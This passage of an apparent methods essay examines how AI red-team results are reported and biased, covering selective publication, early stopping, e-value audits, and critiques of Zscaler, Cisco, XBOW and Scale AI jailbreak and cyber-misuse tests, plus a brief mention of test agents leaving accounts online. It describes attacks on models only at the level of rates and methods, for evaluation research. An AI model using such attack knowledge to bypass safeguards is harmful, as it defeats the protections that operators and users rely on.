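*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives another version, in which the seller has certainly run a test, but the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. Red-team tests can also be inconclusive for many reasons, such as an engagement running out of time or a client withdrawing access halfway through.

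Bad news that was withheld can still come out later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe how a manager who had kept quiet may disclose information after investors learn of a problem from someone else, if it shows that the problem is less serious than investors fear. Similarly, a developer might publish its internal test results only after outsiders have broken its model. The timing would suggest that it had the results all along.

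### How red-team reports measure up to the theory

Unravelling requires that buyers can check what the seller discloses. Outsiders can often check a breach by reproducing it. A clean result is much harder to verify, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers were unskilled or did not try hard. Grossman makes a similar distinction between a doctor's class rank, which a patient can look up, and the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its model withstood extensive red teaming is closer to the second. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that there are no standards for how red-team reports should be structured or what they should disclose, so readers can't easily treat a missing detail as suspicious.

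Buyers also have to know how much information the seller has. Milgrom admits that the model requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests that this requirement could be relaxed by letting the number of pieces of data vary without buyers being able to check it, but the paper does not explore this. Red-team reports often put readers in this position, since readers of a developer's safety report may know that testing took place without knowing how many campaigns there were.

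Some arrangements would reveal that a result exists without revealing what it is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, describes a clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require public disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. Trial registries do something similar in medicine. Andrews and Kasy call this censoring, as opposed to truncation, in which readers don't know that the missing studies exist. Under censoring, readers can apply Manski's bounds and can distinguish a developer that withheld its results from one that never tested.

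Disclosure must also have few drawbacks, which is not true of publishing attack methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, warns that releasing exact prompts could help people misuse models and would make it harder to establish that developers had not trained their models on the test. Its solution is to publish aggregate results and give affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold methods but a weak one for withholding the total number of engagements, because a count of engagements and breaches contains no prompts. Confidentiality is a better reason when a vendor has so few clients that a total could identify them.

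Uncertainty about these costs can make published bad news hard to interpret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models sellers whose disclosure costs are private and random, and finds that uncertainty about those costs can lead sellers to disclose unfavourable news systematically. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result may therefore have had unusual reasons to do so, and may not have published its other embarrassing results.

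Finally, readers have to pay attention and be suspicious. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. If a vendor's audience will read only three case studies, the vendor will publish its three best breaches whether it had three or 12, so readers can't infer from the lack of a fourth report that there was no fourth breach. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in real markets, where sellers delay or bury bad news or make their products harder to compare. It considers these problems central to AI, because suppliers can highlight good benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks.

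### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Medicine provides an unusually complete measurement of selective publication. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application, state in advance how they will analyse it, and report the results to the agency, whatever they are. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched the medical literature for each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they could not find.

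| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

According to the FDA, 51 percent of the trials were positive. In the published literature, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) were positive. The 95% intervals, 39 to 63 percent and 84 to 99 percent, do not overlap.

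Missing trials account for only half of the gap. Journals published 97 percent of the companies' positive trials and 39 percent of the others. If the journals had reported every published trial as the FDA judged it, 37 of 51 would have been positive, or 73 percent. The rest of the gap came from the 11 trials whose articles presented a positive result in place of the disappointing one on the measure the company had planned to use. Nine of those articles left out the original result.

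*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later study of 105 trials that included these 74, found another distortion. Journals had published 15 negative trials as negative, but five of those had abstracts that concluded that the treatment worked.

The selection exaggerated the drugs' benefits, but each of the 12 drugs still worked better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. They could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished.

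The problem has since become smaller. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others. For the older drugs, by the 2022 study's count, they had accurately published 4 of the 37 trials that were not positive. Published results exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs, down from 0.10 for the older ones. New rules on registering trials probably contributed, and lawsuits and bad publicity may have too.

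### How far the comparison with red teaming goes

Like drug companies, developers and vendors pay for tests whose results affect their sales, and they often control what becomes public. The antidepressant trials show that this can badly distort a body of evidence even when the individual studies are large, randomised and run by professionals. They also show that counting unpublished tests is not enough, because published results can be distorted too. A red team that redefines success after seeing its transcripts is acting much like a company that switches the main result of a trial, and it may be harder to catch. Turner and colleagues could compare each article with a plan that the FDA already held, but an outsider without such a plan has nothing to compare a red-team report with.

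The size of the bias in these trials does not carry over to AI red-teaming. Nobody can repeat the calculation there, because no agency holds a complete file of red-team engagements as the FDA does for the trials. The ratio could be smaller than in medicine or far larger. A vendor that publishes on its own website avoids editorial review, but it also doesn't risk a journal rejecting its null results.

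Drug companies all benefit from the same kind of result, but vendors benefit from successful attacks and developers from failed ones. A correction for selective publication that suits vendors' reports would therefore make developers' reports even more misleading. Unpublished results also affect their claims differently. A vendor's claim that it broke three systems is true whatever it left out, but a developer's claim that no tester has broken its model is false if even one breach went unpublished.

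AI developers also have more innocent reasons to leave out a red-team result than drug companies have to leave out a trial. The 74 trials tested drugs whose chemistry stayed the same, so old results were still informative. A developer that finds a breach before release may fix it and launch a different version. The breach is then little evidence of whether the same attack works on the released version. It is still evidence of how often the developer's models fail when first tested, which helps predict whether the next attack on the released version will succeed.

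## Attackers who adapt and tests that stop at the first breach

A tester who publishes every result can still report a misleading failure rate. The usual formulas assume that the tester fixed the number of attacks in advance and that every attack had the same chance of success. But red teamers usually base each attack on how the system responded to the last one, and they often stop once an attack succeeds.

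### Stopping when something breaks

Suppose that 1 percent of attacks on a system succeed, and that a tester keeps attacking until one does. The tester then reports one success divided by the number of attempts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the average of that fraction when the true rate is p:

average reported rate = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

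When the true rate is 1 percent, the average reported rate is 4.7 percent. When the true rate is 10 percent, the average reported rate is 26 percent. These averages are too high because a tester who happens to succeed on the first attempt reports a rate of 100 percent. If 100 testers each stopped at their first breach and the true rate was 1 percent, dividing their 100 successes by their combined attempts would give a figure close to 1 percent, but this correction isn't possible with a single engagement.

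Choosing attacks based on earlier results also biases measured success rates, sometimes downwards. A tester who drops attacks that fail early and repeats the ones that work will, on average, underestimate each attack's success rate, because attacks with unlucky starts are dropped before more trials can raise their measured rates. Reporting only the most successful attack biases the result upwards. If five attacks each succeed 10 percent of the time and the tester tries each one ten times, the best of the five will show a success rate of about 22 percent on average. Shin and colleagues show that when a tester combines these practices, the net bias can be upwards or downwards.

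Confidence intervals have a related problem if the tester keeps checking them. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 1 percent, and a tester makes up to 100 independent attempts, calculating a 95% lower bound after each. As soon as the bound exceeds 1 percent, the tester stops and announces that the rate does too. This happens if the first success comes within 5 attempts, the second within 35 or the third within 82. The chance of a false announcement is 11 percent, more than double the intended maximum of 5 percent. A tester who checked only once, after the hundredth attempt, would need at least four successes to make the announcement, and would have a 1.8 percent chance of making it falsely.

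Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock also calculated how often researchers would find a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments if they tested at the 5 percent level each time they looked at the data.

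| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level each time researchers look at the data, such as about 1 percent for ten looks. In one lymphoma trial, 53 percent of patients responded to one drug combination and 34 percent to the other. That difference would have been significant in an ordinary test, but not at the 1.6 percent level required for five looks. The remedy works only if researchers decide in advance how many times they will look, which is hard for a red team that follows its hunches.

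### Why a hundred linked probes make one campaign

When each probe builds on the last, there is no single success rate to estimate. An expert might fail 60 times while learning how a system refuses, find a weakness, and then succeed on 30 of the next 40 probes by varying the same trick. The overall rate of 30 percent describes neither the early probes nor the later ones. An ordinary interval around it would treat all 100 probes as independent, each with the same chance of success. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, and thinks that counting its probes separately is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

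Kaur counts a second campaign as an independent trial only if the testers start over with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. A new human tester therefore shouldn't see the first one's notes. The system also has to be back in its original condition, without memories of the first campaign or filters the developer added because of it. AISI's tests in July 2026 did not meet this standard, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left online. Even testers who have never met may have learned the same tricks, so their campaigns can still be correlated.

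Suppose ten testers run separate campaigns of 100 probes each, and three of them break the system. The success rate is three out of ten campaigns, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 65 percent. Reporting this as three breaches in 1,000 probes would give a rate of 0.3 percent and an interval from 0.06 to 0.9 percent. The second interval is much narrower because the calculation assumes that linked probes are independent. Reporting the rate per probe also hides the finding that matters most to the system's owner, that a skilled attacker has a substantial chance of getting in.

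### Testing a claim by betting against it

Anytime-valid inference is a family of methods whose error guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a betting game. The tester bets against a claim, and a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

Take the claim that a system's failure rate is at most 1 percent. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on every attempt. Each failure multiplies the stake by 10, and each pass multiplies it by 0.909. At a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, the bet is fair:

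0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1.

If the system fails twice in ten tests, the stake grows to 10 × 10 × 0.909^8, or about 47. The order of the failures makes no difference. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the tester rejects the claim once the stake reaches 1/0.05, or 20, and 47 is well above that.

The stake at the end of such a game is called an e-value. The running stake is a test martingale if every bet is exactly fair. An e-process is a more general version that also covers claims about a range of rates. In this example, the stake is the likelihood ratio between a failure rate of 10 percent and one of 1 percent.

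The guarantee holds because choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable on average. If the claim is true, no bet is expected to make money, so the average final stake is at most 1 under any stopping rule. Suppose the tester plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5 percent, the average final stake would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, because the stake can never be negative. The chance is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the tester continues. Ville proved this in 1939 and, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

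The argument requires only that, if the claim is true, each attack has at most a 1 percent chance of success given everything that happened before it. The attempts need not be independent, so the tester can choose each attack after seeing the last result. But when attacks are chosen this way, rejecting the claim shows only that at least one of them had more than a 1 percent chance of success. It doesn't establish the average success rate of attacks in general.

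E-values also let testers extend a study because the early results looked interesting. Chugg and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1, which is promising but inconclusive, so the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. A p-value recalculated from all 80 patients would be wrong, because the second group was added in response to the first group's results. Even without the extension, the original p-value is invalid if a different result would have led the boss to extend the trial. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the e-values from the two groups. A red team whose stake grew fourfold in the first week and sixfold in an unplanned second week would have a combined e-value of 24.

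This freedom weakens the conclusion that the same results can support. For a system that fails 1 percent of the time, an ordinary test with exactly ten planned attempts would put the probability of two or more failures at 0.4 percent. A stake of 47 guarantees only that the probability of ever reaching that stake is at most 1/47, or 2.1 percent. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) report that confidence intervals must extend about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of two. Matching the width of an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many observations. They argue that the average study need not be much larger, because researchers can stop early when the answer is clear, but that the extra width is wasted if nobody was going to adapt anything.

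The odds also have to suit the kind of failure the tester expects. With multipliers of 10 and 0.909, the stake tends to grow only if the system fails more than about 4 percent of the time. A system that fails on 2 percent of attempts violates the claim, but the tester's stake would usually shrink, so a small stake doesn't prove that the claim is true. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bet that always returns exactly the amount staked and so can never reveal anything.

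### An audit with two opposing bets

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to testers who search for a system's weak spots. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use (5 percent in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold.

The audit tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until the evidence rejects them. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m tests, the auditor will home in on a failure mode and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a weakness, while rejecting the auditor's null means that it passed this particular audit. The procedure is as follows:

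1. Start a separate stake of 1 against each null.
2. Choose a group of inputs, using everything learned so far.
3. Draw a case at random from that group, run the system on it and score the response.
4. Update the stake against the model's null. If it exceeds 20, stop and report a failure mode.
5. Once the budget of m tests has run out, update the stake against the auditor's null as well. If it exceeds 20, stop and report a pass.
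6. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 85 percent accuracy and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is only 60 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake against the model's null hypothesis by 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.71. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to report a failure mode. The most powerful version of the method adjusts these odds as results come in. It also divides the stake among bets that start at different times, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak group.

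A pass takes longer to detect. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, no valid test can detect a pass more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, because the auditor might still find a breach in the remaining tests.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated scores. The flawed versions of the system fell below the 85 percent accuracy threshold in chemistry, scoring 25 to 40 percent in the worst version and 60 to 77 percent in the mildest. The adaptive auditor was a small set of neural networks that retrained after every result to predict where the system would fail. Across 100 simulated audits of each version, each limited to 250 questions, it found the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only about 15 to 25 questions.

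The fixed-plan auditors often passed the flawed systems. The passes were mathematically correct, since the systems had survived those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. They also prove that, as the budget grows without limit, a pass does mean that no failure mode exists, provided the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually. Nobody has shown that a human red team meets that condition.

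The second experiment used real results from a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and again detected the problem more often than the fixed plans. A third experiment, which used simulated scores for a bird photograph classifier, showed a similar pattern.

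### What ten to fifty hand-picked tests can show

Developers often check a system with only 10 to 50 cases they picked themselves, and Zhou and colleagues designed the method for them. An auditor can choose a group of cases on a hunch, but has to draw cases from it at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use. If someone writes the cases instead, the result applies only to the kind of cases that person writes. A failure may then come from a group that makes up less than 5 percent of use, and the system may pass only because the writer didn't think of the cases where it fails.

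A suite this small can expose a weakness but will rarely support a pass. With a threshold of 85 percent, each right answer can multiply the stake against the auditor's null by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so it takes at least 19 right answers to reach 20 times the starting stake. With the budget of 40 tests that Zhou and colleagues mostly used, a pass is possible only from around the 58th test.

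The method is also a poor fit for some red teaming. A strange string of characters that makes a system give dangerous answers would probably never make up 5 percent of ordinary use, so the system could pass the audit and still be vulnerable to anyone who knew the string. The experiments also did not involve human attackers, and Zhou and colleagues leave teams of humans and AI agents to future work.

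### What better statistics cannot repair

Betting does not solve the problem of unpublished campaigns. Ter Schure and colleagues distinguish publication bias, in which someone hides data, from accumulation bias, in which earlier results influence which studies take place. Anytime-valid methods deal only with the second. Suppose a vendor runs 20 independent campaigns against systems that all meet the 1 percent standard. Each campaign has up to a 5 percent chance of reaching a stake of 20, so there is up to a 64 percent chance that the vendor will have at least one such campaign to publish.

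A reader who had all 20 results could average the stakes. Chugg and colleagues note that an average of e-values is also a valid e-value, even if the campaigns influenced one another. One stake of 47 and 19 near zero average about 2.4, which is very weak evidence.

Changing the method also doesn't fix a wrong definition of success. Suppose a system never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of its harmless responses. After 200 attempts with ten false flags, a stake of 1 has grown to about 137. The tester would confidently reject the true claim that the system fails at most 1 percent of the time, because the bet was on how often the judge flags responses.

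Finally, a model's performance in the worst case a tester finds can be much worse than its average performance in ordinary use. In the clinical notes, accuracy was 58 percent in the weakest category and 88 percent on average. Estimating an average requires a defined population. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to bound a language model's average risk while choosing which samples to evaluate. A tester cannot convert the success rate of an adversarial search into an average without knowing how likely each case was to be chosen.

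### Exploring without claiming a rate

Many red teams don't need any of these methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that not all red teaming can or should produce measurements, because some of its value lies in revealing problems nobody had thought to measure. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red teaming as a contest to find the most breaches. They want teams to examine the wider setting too, including how the system is developed and what incentives its builders have.

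Statistical rules could make red teams worse at finding flaws. A tester who has to define groups, budgets and success criteria before starting may ignore a strange response that fits none of them. Repeating a known attack 50 times to estimate its success rate more precisely also takes time the tester could have spent looking for a different flaw. If the purpose is to fix the system, one reproducible breach with a clear explanation is often more useful than a precise success rate.

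Such a team should not make claims about rates. It can say that it found four ways to make an assistant leak private data and describe the circumstances, but not that the assistant leaks data 40 percent of the time or that most assistants do. The same applies to a team that finds nothing, because "attacks rarely succeed" is also a claim about a rate.

Some readers will calculate a percentage from the counts anyway, so the team should say that it chose its attacks as it went along. If it later wants a success rate, it can take one of the attacks it discovered, keep it unchanged, decide what counts as success and run new trials. It should exclude the trials that led to the discovery, because it picked that attack for having worked in them.

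## What security vendors publish

Security vendors often publish failure rates from red-team tests that they designed, ran and chose to report. These figures are easy to misread even when they are accurate. One example is a case study in Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026). Zscaler is a US cloud-security company, and most of its report describes how businesses use AI, but four pages cover red-team tests in "25+ enterprise environments". The main figures are these:

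- Zscaler launched more than 222,000 attacks, of which about 199,000 "completed successfully without error".
- Every system it tested had at least one critical vulnerability.
- The median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes, and 90 percent of systems failed within 1 hour and 27 minutes.
- In 72 percent of enterprises, the very first test found a critical vulnerability.

The phrase "completed successfully" probably means that an attack ran without a communication error, whether or not it found a flaw. Zscaler bought SplxAI, a company with an automated red-teaming platform, in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025). The case study doesn't name the tool it used, but its categories match those in the platform's manual, so the manual is the best available guide to its terms. The manual lists three possible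 results for each attack: "passed" if the attack did not find the flaw, "failed" if it did, and "error" if communication with the target broke down. The 199,000 therefore probably includes both passed and failed attacks. Dividing it by the 222,000 total gives 90 percent, which would be the share of attacks that ran without an error, not the share that found a flaw.

### What 25 failures out of 25 can show

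The 199,000 attacks, divided evenly among the 25 environments, come to about 8,000 each. If each attack independently had a 3-in-10,000 chance of success, each environment would have a 91 percent chance of failing at least once, and all 25 would fail about 9 percent of the time. The result "25 of 25 failed" is therefore compatible, by itself, with an attack success rate that low.

One enterprise can have several AI systems, so the number of systems may be higher than 25. Zscaler counts vulnerabilities in "pairs" and found security problems in 64 of them (67.3684 percent), safety problems in 61 and "business alignment" problems in 57. The percentages for all three fit a total of 95 pairs, but the case study neither gives the total nor defines a pair. If a pair is one system at one enterprise, each system faced about 2,100 attacks on average, and the 95 systems could all have failed even if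 only about 17 in 10,000 attacks succeeded. On that reading, 31 of the 95 systems had no security problem, so any critical flaws in them were of another kind.

The actual success rates were far higher than these minimums. Zscaler lists ten categories of attack, with failure rates from 30 percent for phishing to 49 percent for bias. If each attack independently has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, a system has a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in the first ten attacks, so most of these systems would probably have failed a much shorter test too.

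The ten categories are the ones with the highest rates, so the average over all categories may be lower. A chart of attack strategies suggests that it was still high. One-shot attacks, which use a single prompt, succeeded 60 percent of the time. The chart lists the same sample size, 135,443, for each of eight strategies, which can't be right because they would add up to more than a million attacks. Zscaler says one-shot attacks had the largest sample. If 135,443 is the size of that sample, about 81,000 one-shot attacks succeeded, so at least 41 percent of all completed attacks did.

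### The first test and the first 16 minutes

The first-test figure of 72 percent is more informative than the 100 percent figure, because later attempts cannot raise it. If there were exactly 25 enterprises, 72 percent is 18 of them, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 51 to 88 percent. The first-test figure would be strong evidence that the systems are weak if "test" meant a single prompt.

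The first test was probably larger than a single prompt. Zscaler's current manual describes a "test run" as a group of probes, each of which makes many separate attack attempts. The case study says a single prompt was enough "in several instances", which would be an odd way to describe 18 enterprises out of 25. If one prompt had usually been enough, the median time to failure should also have been seconds, unless other systems at the same enterprises took much longer to fail. If the first test contained 100 independent attacks, a success rate of 1.3 percent per attack would be enough for 72 percent of enterprises to fail it.

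The 16-minute median is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Customers can limit how many requests the platform sends each minute, and can make it send them one at a time, so sixteen minutes could cover a hundred attacks or several thousand. The probes in a test run also run in sequence, so a system would appear to fail sooner if the customer happened to start with the probe it handled worst.

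### What Zscaler counted as critical

The case study never defines "critical". In SplxAI's *Probe Settings*, each probe has a risk priority of low, medium, high or critical, with a default that depends on the type of target. SplxAI's *Probe Overview* also uses "critical" for a system whose overall score is below 30 out of 100, and notes that users can change the priorities behind the score. If Zscaler counted any failure on a critical-priority probe as a critical vulnerability, the word describes what the probe tested for, not how much damage that particular failure could do.

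Bias had the highest failure rate, at 49 percent, followed by off-topic answers at 47 percent. "Competitor check" had a rate of 45 percent. Most people would not call these failures breaches. According to SplxAI's *Business Alignment*, the off-topic probe tests whether a chatbot strays from its purpose, and the competitor check tests whether it favours a rival's services. A bank would want to fix both problems, but neither gives a criminal access to its accounts. Privacy violations (33 percent) and phishing (30 percent), which are closer to what people fear, had the lowest rates of the ten categories.

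Zscaler used more dramatic language in its report summary and press release than in its case study. The case study gives the time to the first "critical failure", while the summary at the front of the report describes systems that "can be breached in just 16 minutes". In its press release, Zscaler (2026) wrote that 90 percent of systems were "compromised in under 90 minutes". CIO Dive, a trade publication, more carefully described the 16 minutes as the time to a "first major failure" and noted that the failures included biased and off-topic responses.

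### Which companies Zscaler tested

Zscaler does not explain how it chose the 25 or so enterprises. They may have been paying customers, companies trying out the product, or companies that already suspected a problem. It also does not say how many attacks each system faced or how many of the systems were in use. The platform's users can label a target as development, staging or production, and can also test a language model with no application around it. Failures in unfinished products would be weak evidence about released ones.

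If the 25 enterprises had been a random sample, 25 failures would show with 95% confidence that at least 89% of enterprises would fail the same test. Without random selection, no such bound applies. The large number of attacks does not help much, because if the intra-cluster correlation were 0.3, all 199,000 would provide no more information about enterprises in general than 83 independent trials. Zscaler nevertheless concludes that critical failures are "universal traits of enterprise AI systems today".

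Zscaler also had a commercial interest in the results. On the day the report came out, it launched an AI Security Suite that includes automated red teaming and protective filters, and the announcement quoted the 16-minute and 100 percent figures (Zscaler, 2026). The case study is still useful evidence that many business chatbots break their own rules when someone pushes them, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own assistant is to leak customer data.

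### Cisco's 50 prompts

A much smaller test from a year earlier supports a clearer conclusion because its researchers chose their prompts at random. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, ran an automated attack on R1 and several rivals. They used 50 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, and the attack succeeded on all 50 against R1. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports success rates of 26 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 36 to 96 percent for the other models, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the highest. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the test is now mainly of interest for its method.

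The 50 requests were chosen at random, so a reader can generalise from them to the full list of 400. If R1 would have resisted 22 or more of the 400, a random draw of 50 would have had less than a 5 percent chance of including none of them. A reader can therefore be 95 percent confident that the attack would have worked on at least 379.

The sample was also large enough to distinguish R1 from o1-preview, the version of o1 that Cisco tested. R1 failed on all 50 requests. If every model faced the same requests, the two models differed only on the 37 that o1-preview resisted. If they were equally easy to break, each of those differences would be as likely to favour one model as the other, and the chance that all 37 would favour the same model is about one in 70 billion.

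Llama 3.1 resisted only two requests. If it and R1 were equally easy to break, two requests that only one of them resisted would both favor the same model half the time, so the test is no evidence that R1 was easier to break. Singer and colleagues nevertheless wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown "at least partial resistance", although Llama 3.1's resistance consisted of those two requests.

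They also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have weakened R1's safeguards. The comparison offers little support for this. OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason in steps, and attacks on it succeeded least often, while Llama 3.1 was not a reasoning model and did almost as badly as R1. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safeguards, but a test of six models that differ in many ways cannot show which explanation is right.

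Cisco's success rate was the share of requests for which the attack succeeded at least once, and the post does not state how many tries each request received. More tries could have raised every model's rate. Cisco also had a product to sell. The post recommends that businesses buy third-party safeguards, and its method resembles the one in Cisco's AI Defense product. But anyone with HarmBench and a similar attack could have checked the main result cheaply, since the whole assessment cost less than $50.

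### XBOW's 1,060 attacks

XBOW sells AI agents that look for flaws in ordinary websites and software, so its results concern what AI can do to other systems. In March 2026, the company published the post *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026). The 1,060 "attacks" are reports of flaws that the agents submitted to HackerOne, a site where companies invite outsiders to test their systems, so the total would not include attacks that found nothing.

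An earlier post, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, describes what happened to "nearly 1,060" submissions:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| The company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| The company acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it | 303 |
| Someone had already reported it | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The companies had accepted 433 submissions, or about 41 percent, as new problems. In the same post, XBOW writes that program owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, which its own figures contradict. Ziegler's claim of "zero false positives" is harder to judge. XBOW says many of the "informative" reports described flaws that a company's rules excluded, so those reports could be technically correct. Its security team also reviewed the reports before submitting them and may have removed some of the agents' mistakes.

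XBOW is unusually open about how it selected targets. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands, and XBOW built a scoring system to find those that would "maximize our return on investment". The post omits the number of targets that the agents attacked without success, but 130 fixed flaws are still ample proof that AI agents can find real flaws in live systems.

Ziegler goes further and disputes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. He says XBOW's agents do this every day and describes one successful attack with 48 steps. To judge reliability, readers also need to know how many long attacks the agents began and how many they abandoned. Later government tests in which models completed whole network attacks in every finished run are much better evidence for his view than his own example.

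### Scale AI's 1,849 prompts

Scale AI tests models for developers, businesses and governments. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) reports a test of six models on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. People wrote the prompts to cover eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. An LLM judge counted a response as a violation if it was "offensive in orientation" and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

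With this many prompts, chance cannot explain the gap between 44 and 16 percent. If the prompts were independent, the confidence interval around 44 percent would run from about 42 to 46 percent. Prompts that use the same tactic for the same kind of attack are probably alike, but there are 160 combinations of tactic and attack. Even if responses within each combination had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would only widen to about 39 to 49 percent.

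The results below 1 percent are more sensitive to judging errors. They correspond to at most 18 violations, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would produce about half that many.

Scale fixed the set of prompts and reports a rate over the whole set, so readers know the denominator, which they don't for XBOW's agents. But the prompts are not a random sample of what criminals ask for. All 1,849 were single messages, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. A model that refuses a single message may still help someone who spreads the work over a long session.

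They also conclude that open-weight models in general answer much of what frontier models refuse. The 44 percent comes from one model, and the test included only six models, so the comparison between the two groups rests on very few models in each. Scale's clients include frontier developers, who benefit from that conclusion.

### Earlier disputes over security surveys

Computer security had similar arguments long before chatbots. In the 2000s, estimates of the cost of cybercrime came mostly from surveys and ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. Florêncio and Herley (2011) showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how a few answers could dominate such an estimate. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of reported losses adds $200,000 to the national total. A single unverified claim of a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion.

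These surveys often included very few victims. One survey of 4,000 people appeared to base its phishing results on about three victims. In a US government survey of identity theft, researchers discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and roughly tripled it.

Florêncio and Herley also worked out what happens if victims are more likely than others to answer. When victims are rare,

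estimated rate ≈ true rate × (response rate of victims / response rate of non-victims).

This is almost the same as the formula for selective publication of red-team results, because odds and rates are nearly equal when an event is rare. If victims are five times as likely as non-victims to respond, the survey's victim rate will be about five times too high. Florêncio and Herley suspected this kind of bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, because the survey's rate was about ten times as high as estimates from other methods.

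They recommended giving "no weight" to surveys that do not disclose their methods, and asking for the median loss as well as the mean. A mean far above the median is a sign that a few large answers make up most of the total. Zscaler's average of 8,000 attacks per environment could hide the same problem. If one client ran 100,000 of the 199,000 attacks, the category failure rates would mostly describe that client. The median number of attacks per system would help show whether this happened.

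The paper gave readers a way to spot weak estimates, but it could not make anyone publish better ones. Adam Shostack had earlier co-written a book calling security surveys too flawed to be useful as evidence. He praised the paper on his blog but argued for "a small exception" to ignoring all such surveys.

### Licences that forbade reviews

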